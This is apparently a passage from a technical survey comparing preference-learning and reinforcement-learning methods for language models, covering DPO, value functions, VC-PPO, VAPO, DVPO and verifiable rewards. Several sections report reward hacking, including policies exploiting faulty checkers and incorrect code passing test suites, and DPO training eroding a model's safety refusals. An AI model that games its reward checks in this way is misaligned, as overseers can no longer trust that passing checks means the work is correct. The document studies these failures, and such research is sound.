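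The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail, but that hurts both methods. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the formula, each preference corresponds to a one-point difference in score, so A leads C by two points and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three percentages, even though the majority preferences are consistent with the order A, B, C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from this rule and proves that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error. A reward model that gives each answer one score has the same limitation.

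Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examined what happens when the networks cannot represent everything they should. They assumed unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and compared the best policy that each method can reach:

| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Both methods are optimal | Two-stage is at least as good, sometimes better |
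| **Reward model cannot** | Direct is at least as good, sometimes better | Neither is better in general |

The lower left cell gives the direct view its best theoretical support. If the reward model is too simple, the two-stage method trains a capable policy towards the wrong target, while DPO can still find the right policy. Shi and colleagues point out that reward models are sometimes far smaller than policies. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy 175 billion. When the two networks are the same size, however, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the more limited one, because it must predict at every token how the rest of the answer is likely to go.

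*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how badly DPO can do in the upper right cell. There are three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts by giving each the same probability. The policy has only one adjustable number, and raising it makes A more probable and B less probable. The comparisons are plentiful and contain no errors, but nearly all of them are between A and C. DPO raises the number to make A more probable relative to C, which also makes B, the best answer, less probable. With β = 2, A rises from 33% to 51%, B falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88.

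A reward model that could score the three answers separately would learn from the few comparisons involving B. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to DPO's implicit reward during training, which gives DPO some of the same flexibility. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched unseen human preferences more often than DPO did.

### Preferred answers that become less probable

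The DPO formula depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. In the earlier example, the policy gave the Ramaphosa answer 0.45 and the Zuma answer 0.30, for a predicted preference of 61%. Suppose it instead gives them 0.20 and 0.10, and gives "I don't know" 0.70. The correct answer is now less probable than before training, but the predicted preference rises to 65%, so this policy scores better under DPO.

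Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect *likelihood displacement*. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts. That did little harm, since much of the probability went to other spellings such as "yes". But when they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

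The effect can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B to refuse unsafe requests, using comparisons in which refusals were the preferred answers. Its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs of similar answers. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, which tend to be similar for words with similar meanings. An update towards "No" and away from "Never" therefore cancels much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and the remaining update can favour unrelated or even opposite words. The same happens with longer answers whose internal representations are alike. Razin and colleagues developed a score for this similarity, called CHES, and found that removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals. This worked better than the more common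 remedy, adding a term that directly rewards the policy for making the preferred answer probable.

Lowering an answer's probability can be the right update. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO update raises an answer's probability when it wins more comparisons than the current policy predicts. An answer that wins often can therefore lose probability if the policy already overrates it. And if both answers in a pair are mediocre, the policy has to take probability from them to give it to a better one. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that a network that generalises well can shift probability in this way to the best answer, even if that answer never appeared in the data. Without that generalisation, DPO may promote a poor answer instead.

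Researchers have not settled on a fix for displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it occurs on test prompts as well as training examples. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes probability concentrating on outputs the model was already confident about. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance between policies. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue.

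### Answers missing from the data

In the displacement example, the probability of "I don't know" could rise from 0.20 to 0.70 without affecting the formula, because no comparison included that answer. In a two-stage method, the rise would probably affect the objective, because the reward model and KL penalty both apply to answers the policy generates during training. DPO is derived from the same penalty, but it never samples from the policy during training, so it can't measure the penalty on the answers the policy now gives.

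Song and colleagues explain this as a difference in coverage, measured by the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which is how much more often a policy gives an answer than the reference policy does. DPO is certain to find the best policy only if this ratio has a reasonable limit for every possible policy. Two-stage training needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer one time in a million. A policy that always gives that answer has a ratio of one million and a KL distance of 13.8. If the penalty keeps the distance below 5, two-stage training excludes that policy, but DPO doesn't guarantee that it will. They show that, in the worst case, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL distance from the reference policy.

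Song and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is incomplete. A policy could give the rare answer a tenth of the time, 100,000 times as often as the reference policy, and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its KL distance would be only about 1.1. The reward model's training data may also contain nothing like that answer.

HyPO keeps DPO's formula for the comparisons but also samples answers from the current policy to measure the KL penalty. These answers don't need labels, and HyPO, like DPO, doesn't need a separate reward model. HyPO did better than DPO at summarising forum posts and on general chat tests, and its summarising policy also stayed closer to the reference policy.

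### Online DPO

A more thorough remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of what the policy currently writes. This is *online DPO*, and each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. A judge decides which answer is better.
3. DPO updates the policy on the new pairs, and the next round begins.

In the experiments for a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the policy generated 25 answers to each prompt. A reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed the new preference pair.

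How directly online DPO optimises the policy depends on the judge. With human judges, it needs no reward model, but people have to keep labelling answers throughout training. With a reward model as the judge, it is a two-stage method that uses DPO's formula instead of PPO. This version overcomes the objection about unseen answers by bringing back the reward model that DPO had removed.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes research in which repeated rounds of DPO outperformed training on fixed data. It adds that a nominally offline method effectively becomes online if developers keep refreshing its data. In Shi and colleagues' theory, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and two-stage training when the policies and reward models can express the same functions but neither can represent the ideal. But if only the policy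 network is too weak, new comparisons may not close the gap to two-stage training.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

DPO and its variants are widely used, although developers of the most capable models seldom rely on fixed comparisons alone. In October 2025, Gopalan and colleagues credited DPO with allowing both companies and open-source developers to train models on preferences quickly and cheaply. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to a 2026 conference, calls DPO ubiquitous. But it also finds that training the most capable models almost always includes a reward model followed by online reinforcement learning, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learn from their own newly written answers. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still describe the two-stage method as the standard and DPO as the most notable alternative. None of these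 sources counts how many developers use each method.

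## The case for learning the value function first

Reward models and DPO are both ways of finding out what people prefer. In classical control, the reward is often known from the start. A chess program can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but only at the end of the game, perhaps dozens of moves after the one that decided it, so the hard part is judging how good a position is mid-game.

Supporters of the value-first view want the program to learn to predict the return before it changes how it acts. If the program has an accurate Q(s, a) for every action, it can act well by taking the action with the highest value, without looking further ahead. Sutton and Barto say the key idea of reinforcement learning is to use value functions to organise the search for good policies.

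### Policy iteration

The standard way to turn values into a policy is *policy iteration*:

1. Evaluate the current policy by computing its value function.
2. Improve the policy by switching, in every state, to the action with the highest Q under those values. The result is called the *greedy* policy.
3. Repeat both steps until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a program starts in state S, where it can go Left or Right. Left ends the task with a reward of 1. Right gives no reward and leads to state T, where the program can stop for a reward of 0 or continue for a reward of 3. The best plan is to go Right and then continue. But the initial policy chooses Left and Right equally often, and at T it stops 80% of the time and continues 20%. Without discounting, T is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 under this policy.

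| Round | Policy being evaluated | Value of T | Q(S, Left) | Q(S, Right) | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S: either way; T: goes on 20% of the time | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | Left; go on |
| 2 | S: Left; T: always goes on | 3 | 1 | 3 | Right; go on |
| 3 | S: Right; T: always goes on | 3 | 1 | 3 | No change |

The first improvement picks Left, because 1 is more than 0.6. It also changes the policy at T, where going on is worth 3 and stopping is worth nothing. The value of T rises to 3 only when the program evaluates this new policy, and Right then becomes the better choice. If the program had kept 0.6 as the value of T, it would have kept choosing Left and earned 1 instead of 3. The 0.6 was correct for the old policy, but the program no longer followed that policy.

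Each round still helped. The value of S was 0.8 under the initial policy, 1 after the first improvement and 3 after the second. The *policy improvement theorem* guarantees that exact evaluation never leads to a worse policy. Let π be the old policy and π′ the greedy one. By construction, taking one action from π′ and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout:

Vπ(s) ≤ Qπ(s, π′(s)) for every state s

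The same holds in whatever state comes next, so taking two actions from π′ before returning to π is at least as good as taking one. Repeating the argument to the end of the task gives Vπ(s) ≤ Vπ′(s). If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that choose one action per state. Every round produces a strictly better policy unless the current one is already optimal, so the process must end at an optimal policy.

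Policy iteration often ends quickly. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a manager moves up to five hire cars a night between two locations that hold up to 20 cars each. The problem has 441 states, and policy iteration finds the optimal policy after four improvements.

The values do not always have to be accurate, either. In another example, a program moves around a grid of 16 squares and receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches one of two corners. Moving at random, it needs between 14 and 22 steps on average, depending on where it starts. Choosing moves greedily from the values of this random policy reduces that to between one and three steps, which is optimal. The usual algorithm computes the values in repeated sweeps over the grid. After three sweeps, its estimates are all three steps or fewer, which is far too low, but they already rank the moves correctly, so the greedy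 policy is the same as with exact values.

Most practical algorithms alternate between partial evaluation and partial improvement of the policy, which Sutton and Barto call generalised policy iteration. The two processes interfere with each other because each improvement makes the value function out of date. PPO has the same structure, so it has to keep updating its critic as the policy changes.

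### How much value errors can cost

The proof of the improvement theorem needs exact values, which are out of reach in large problems. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, so a program has to estimate most values from similar states. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the *optimal* value, which is the return from that state under the best policy. Then the greedy policy loses at most this much return from any state, in the form given by *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023):

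loss ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the state where the loss L is largest. The greedy policy takes the wrong action there only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as the right one's. The estimate may be up to ε too high for the state that the wrong action leads to and up to ε too low for the state that the right action leads to, so the wrong choice loses at most 2γε after discounting. The policy then continues from a state where it loses at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

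With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 1.8. With γ = 0.99 it is 19.8, because the program may repeat the same small mistake for about a hundred steps before discounting makes it negligible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return at γ = 0.99 is 100, so errors of 0.1 could reduce the return by about a fifth of that maximum. This is the worst case, and the grid example shows that much larger errors can leave the return unchanged. If the rewards are also estimates, their errors raise the limit further.

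The bound depends on how far the estimates are from the optimal values, so accuracy for the current policy is not enough. In the example with S and T, the estimate of 0.6 for T was exactly right for the initial policy but 2.4 below the optimal value. Singh and Yee also point out that their result doesn't show how to get good estimates, and they mention informal reports that this could be quite difficult.

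For language models the formula gives no limit, because γ is usually 1. The same argument does limit the loss to 2ε per token, but these losses add up. If a correct answer earns 1 and ε is 0.1, the total limit reaches 1, the largest possible loss, after about five tokens. Developers who use value models for long answers therefore rely on experiments to show that the models help.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

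Errors do more damage when a program picks the highest of several estimates. Suppose a state has ten actions with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, because taking the maximum selects the action with the highest error. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *maximisation bias*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint. In its example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, the highest estimate among three worthless options averages 0.85.

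If the program makes only one choice, the bias does no harm here, since all ten actions are equally good. It can do harm when the inflated estimate affects an earlier choice. Suppose T offered ten actions that all ended with a reward of 0. With these errors, the estimated value of T would average 1.54, which is more than the 1 available for going Left, so the program would usually go Right and earn nothing. In general, the program overestimates states with many poorly known actions, and a greedy policy tends to head for them.

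One remedy, *double learning*, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and a second, independent set to estimate its value. The second estimate is then 0 on average, as it should be. PPO doesn't take a maximum, because its critic predicts the average return under the current policy. But the policy can still learn to favour tokens whose value the critic overestimates.

### Generalised advantage estimation

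PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages with a method called *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed it and used it to teach simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run. It starts from the change in the prediction at each step, plus any reward received:

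δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic expected. The advantage adds up this δ and all later ones, giving each less weight the further away it is:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the sum gives to later steps. With λ = 0, only the immediate reward and the critic's next prediction count. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the later predictions cancel and the advantage is the actual return minus V(Sₜ).

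Suppose a model writes a proof in three steps. The critic's predicted chance of success is 0.5 before the first step, 0.6 before the second and 0.2 before the third, and the finished proof is wrong and earns 0. With γ = 1, the advantages are:

| Step | Predicted value before the step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.60 |
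| 3 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With λ = 0, the first step gets credit and the second gets most of the blame, which is correct if the critic's predictions are accurate. With λ = 1, the first step shares the blame for a mistake made after it. This misplaced blame averages out over many proofs, but the individual estimates are noisy, so the model needs more examples to learn.

Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic biases the direction of the policy's updates when λ is below 1, but not when λ = 1, however bad its predictions are. They consider bias more serious than noise, because bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data, while more data reduces noise.

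The GAE paper also connects the method with reward shaping. δ is the original reward plus γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), so it is a shaped reward with the critic's prediction as the potential Φ. The shaping moves the signal of success or failure closer to the step that caused it, and λ then discounts any signal that arrives later.

### PPO's collapse on long reasoning

By early 2025, developers were training models to reason for thousands of tokens before answering, and PPO often failed at this. In the ByteDance study *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the model's answers became much shorter soon after training began and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule-based checker that ignored length, so they looked for the cause in the advantages and found that these were systematically inflated for tokens near the start of an answer.

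They traced this to how the critic was initialised. Developers commonly start it as a copy of a reward model, which learns to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores because they are incomplete. As a critic, the copy therefore predicts higher values as the answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. Each rise looks like a small improvement, and GAE adds them up.

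If the prediction rises by 0.01 with every token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end gets a false advantage of about 0.2, while a token with only ten increases left gets 0.08. The policy learns to favour tokens that come early in an answer, and Yuan and colleagues conclude this is why the answers get shorter.

The critic also recovers slowly because the final reward has little effect on what it learns early in a long answer. With λ = 0.95, the reward's weight falls by 5% for each token further back, to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, a hundred tokens from the end. The critic instead learns almost entirely from its own later predictions, which are also wrong.

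Their method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), makes two changes. One is *value pretraining*, which takes place before the policy starts to change:

1. Freeze the policy and have it generate answers continuously.
2. Train the critic to predict the final reward of each answer from every point in it. This corresponds to λ = 1, so the critic doesn't learn from its own predictions.
3. Stop when the prediction error has become low, save the critic and use it to start the normal PPO training.

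Learning the value function first is the evaluation step of policy iteration. The error drops quickly while the critic learns the right range of values, then slowly while it learns which tokens make success more likely.

The other change is to use a different λ for each network during PPO training. The critic keeps λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength, while the policy uses a lower λ to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues argue that this adds no bias, whatever the value function. Under Schulman and colleagues' analysis, that claim is too strong, because a λ below 1 adds bias whenever the critic is wrong.

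They tested VC-PPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The scores are the percentages solved in a single attempt, with the problem and answer limited to about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 1 for both networks | 29.4 |
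| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The second row is the most informative for the value-first view. With λ = 1 for the policy, the critic supplies only a baseline to subtract from the final reward, much as the group average does in GRPO, and the result was worse than GRPO's. VC-PPO beat GRPO only when the policy also used the critic's predictions from the middle of the answer, scoring 41.3 with λ = 0.95 and 41.9 with λ = 0.99. With λ = 0.9, it scored only 34.3.

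More value pretraining was not always better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits when pretrained for more than 100 steps. Fifty steps were clearly too few on AIME, but the evidence for a peak at exactly 100 is weak, since 100 and 150 steps gave nearly equal results on science questions (48.5 and 48.4) and programming problems (8.6 and 8.9).

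With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8% of the AIME problems and GRPO solved 38.9%. GRPO did slightly better on the science questions, with 49.4% to VC-PPO's 48.8%. Most of the training problems were mathematical, so the experiment shows an advantage for VC-PPO in the trained subject and hardly any outside it.

### VAPO's ablations

A month later, ByteDance's *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger version of the argument. It argues that methods with a critic can reach higher performance than those without one, provided that developers can train the critic well. A good critic makes the advantage estimates less noisy, and it can identify the step that made an answer wrong and apply what it has learned from one answer to similar ones.

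VAPO keeps VC-PPO's two changes and adds five others. One adapts the policy's λ to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × l)

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The advantage then draws mainly on the next 50 or 500 tokens, roughly 5% of the answer in both cases, whereas a fixed λ of 0.95 gives a reach of about 20 tokens for any answer. Near the start of a long answer the final reward still has almost no weight, so the policy depends on the critic's predictions there. The other four changes don't concern the critic. Yue and colleagues removed each of the seven changes in turn and measured the average score on the 2024 AIME problems, again with Qwen2.5-32B:

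| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without length-adapted λ | 45 |
| Without a looser upper limit on probability increases | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without repeated sampling of each problem | 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
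| DAPO, a method without a critic | 50 |

The three largest losses came from removing the value-estimation changes, and without value pretraining the model collapsed as it does under ordinary PPO. The losses total 123 points, but full VAPO is only 55 points better than PPO, so the changes must depend heavily on one another.

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is also only partly due to the critic. Two of VAPO's other changes came from DAPO, but the extra imitation of correct answers did not. Without it, VAPO scored 54, a lead of four points. Still, VAPO's result was repeatable, with peak scores of 60 to 61 in three runs, and it matched DAPO's score in 60% as many training steps.

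These ablations show that a bad critic can ruin training and that initialising it better can prevent this, but not that the resulting critic is accurate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adopted both of VC-PPO's changes and found them insufficient for learning good values. Other comparisons from 2026 address when a critic is worth training.

### DVPO's frozen value model

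VC-PPO pretrains the critic and then keeps updating it. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), which trains one "global" value model on existing data, freezes it and uses it to train the policy. Policy training then needs neither a reward model nor a critic that changes with the policy.

Huang and colleagues observe that in RLHF, people's judgements are usually all collected before policy training begins, so a critic that learns from a fixed reward model receives no new information about what people want. They conclude that fitting a reward model and then a critic is "informationally equivalent" to fitting a value model directly to the same data. They add that rewards are "largely policy-invariant", since a correct answer is correct whichever model wrote it.

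The value model is trained on scored answers that many different models wrote to the same prompts. It estimates Q(τ, s, a), where s is the text so far, a is the next token and τ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, included to indicate what kind of policy will finish the answer. During policy training, the value model is frozen and its output replaces the advantage in PPO's objective.

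DVPO did well on three chat benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions:

| Method | MT-Bench (0–10) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.90 | 20.6 | 34.4 |
| DPO | 7.01 | 32.6 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 7.53 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| PPO | 7.55 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| DVPO | 7.72 | 39.2 | 42.6 |

When Huang and colleagues started from the base version of the same model, DVPO's lead over PPO nearly disappeared, at 11.8 to 11.7 on Arena-Hard and 11.3 to 11.1 on AlpacaEval 2. DVPO more clearly reduced time and memory use. A training step took 48 seconds with DVPO and 70 with PPO, and each processor needed 60 gigabytes of memory instead of 79, because DVPO was training only the policy.

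Huang and colleagues also report that the frozen model predicts values better than PPO's critic. On test data, it gave the better of two answers the higher score 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the critic. But this test measured how well each network ranks finished answers, which is what reward models are trained to do, and not how well it predicts the outcome of an unfinished one.

One of their examples raises the same doubt. The question is whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia. One answer begins by saying that Beijing is not an island, and the other begins by saying that it is. The model gives the word "not" a high value of 0.21, but the next word, "an", gets −0.46 in the correct answer and −0.48 in the wrong one. A forecast of the final reward should have stayed higher after the correct "not".

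### Whether a value can outlive its policy

The weak point of the argument is the inference that values barely depend on the policy because rewards don't depend on it at all. In the example with S and T, the rewards are 1 for Left, 0 for stopping at T and 3 for going on, whatever the policy. But the value of T is 0.6 under one policy and 3 under another. A model trained on the first policy and then frozen would make the program choose Left forever, even though the model had complete information about the rewards.

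The same can happen with text. Suppose a language model can start a proof by induction but usually makes a mistake before the end. An opening that sets up an induction then has a low value, and training makes such openings rarer. If the model later becomes good at finishing these proofs, the openings are worth more, but the value model would not reflect that unless it was updated.

The claim of equivalence therefore holds for information about preferences but not for information about the policy. New answers contain no new human judgements, but they show what the policy now does after each opening, and a critic learns from that. This difference is easy to miss in Huang and colleagues' proof because the proof assumes that the frozen model stays within a small error of Q for the policy being trained. In the example, Q(S, Right) moves from 0.6 to 3, so any single frozen estimate is wrong by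 at least 1.2 for one of the two policies.

DVPO addresses this problem by giving the value model τ, a sample of the policy's behaviour. If τ shows that the policy now continues at T, the frozen model could in principle raise its estimate to 3. This works only if the developer draws new samples as the policy changes, the pretraining data include policies that continue at T, and the samples reveal that behaviour. Since τ consists of answers to other questions, it may show the policy's style and general ability but not what it does at T.

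Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V₀*, warn that DVPO may fail to distinguish policies whose answers begin similarly. Their value model instead receives a list of earlier prompts and whether the policy succeeded on each. It predicts success on a new prompt, but not from a partly written answer. Shan and colleagues found that even GPT-5 predicted values poorly when it had too little information about the model whose solutions it was evaluating. They give their critic that model's size and recent success rate, which improved results throughout training.

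Huang and colleagues describe their value model as both "policy-agnostic" and "policy-conditioned". If values barely depended on the policy, τ would be unnecessary. A more plausible reason for DVPO's good results is that the policy changed little. The experiments used a KL penalty to keep it near the reference policy, where values learned from similar models may remain roughly right. VC-PPO's experiments had no KL penalty and were meant to teach much longer reasoning, so a frozen critic would have been riskier.

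Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggest periodically updating the value model with new preference data. To solve the problem at T, the new data would have to include answers from the current policy. This would bring back the evaluation step of policy iteration, but run it less often.

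## The case for rewards that can be checked

VC-PPO's critic learned to predict the reward given by a rule-based checker. Supporters of verifiable rewards think large-scale reinforcement learning should use such checks, because a reward model can misjudge the unfamiliar answers that a policy starts to write during training. A program that compares two numbers applies the same rule to every answer.

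Researchers call this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that RLVR is appealing because the checks are cheap, need no human annotation and seem hard to game. They cite an earlier review that presents RLVR as nearly the end of *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward, on the grounds that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

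### DeepSeek's choice

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base language model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model received rule-based rewards for correct final answers to maths problems, for code that passed a set of tests, and for using the required format. After 10,400 updates it solved 77.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 15.6%.

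DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the process. The rules did not score the reasoning itself because DeepSeek suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

The report includes an example of the problem. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons judged by its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, because no rule could score general requests. As the policy trained against this reward model, the predicted reward rose but results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. In R1's final training stage, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates. The example is only indirect evidence for using rules to score mathematics, because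 a helpfulness score doesn't test programming, and programming skill could decline even if the score measured helpfulness correctly.

### From sampled answers to an update

One of the maths problems in DeepSeek's report comes down to finding the positive integer n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The answer is 12, because 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145². Under R1-Zero's training method, such a problem goes through these steps:

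1. The policy writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning and a final number in a box.
2. A program finds the number in the box and compares it with 12. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains.
3. Another rule adds a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. If all 16 answers do this, the extra reward has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.
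4. Suppose four answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
5. GRPO makes every token in the four correct answers more probable and every token in the other twelve less probable. Each update combines 32 problems, so it draws on 512 answers.

The check covers only the final number, so an answer that reached 12 by guessing, or through two errors that cancelled out, would also get +1.73.

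The program can also reject a correct answer. Suppose one of the four responses had "twelve" in the box and the program rejected it. That response's advantage would be −0.48 instead of +1.73, and training would make a correct answer less likely.

### False positives and false negatives

Rejecting a correct answer is a *false negative*, and accepting a wrong one is a *false positive*. Gupta and Joshi find that rules for comparing answers mostly produce false negatives. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, one checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Error rates also depend heavily on a checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Test suites for code tend to produce false positives, because a wrong program can pass every test.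 On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker allowed to keep trying found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors of both kinds affect GRPO. A correct answer earns 1 unless the checker wrongly rejects it, and a wrong answer earns 1 only if the checker wrongly accepts it. On average, the correct answer's reward is therefore higher by

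J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

For the MATH-500 checker, J is about 0.90. In Rad and colleagues' simplest model, the policy's chance p of giving a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other terms can't be negative, so the sign of J decides the direction. With a positive J wrong answers become rarer, with J = 0 there is no systematic change, and with a negative J the policy gets worse. Nothing changes when p = 1 either, because a policy that never solves a problem gives the checker no correct answer to reward.

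To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt before training. These are the averages over five runs:

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
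| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive and collapsed when it was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors only slow learning down, so a noisy run with a positive J eventually catches up. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they would have caught up. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. In their theory, a policy trained with a penalty settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a noisier reward leaves it with more wrong answers.

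Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger model, Qwen3 8B, tolerated more wrong verdicts on simple Python problems. Reversing the verdicts on all the answers to a prompt, for 20% of prompts, lowered the final test score by less than one percentage point. Doing this for 30% of prompts lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

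Reversing the verdicts on a whole group of answers reverses every advantage in that group. If this happens 20% of the time, the average signal keeps 60% of its strength (80% correct minus 20% reversed). Errors in the verdicts on individual answers also change the ranking within a group, and they did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, the best score was 86.4% instead of 90.0%, although that comparison rests on only two noisy runs.

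Models also differ in how much noise they can withstand. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fixed share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still positive, at 0.4.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

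Real checkers rarely make mistakes at random. If a checker always accepts answers containing a certain phrase, the policy can learn to include that phrase, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could check these exactly, and then introduced one fault at a time into the checker used for training. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model solved on the first attempt, according to the exact checker:

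| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
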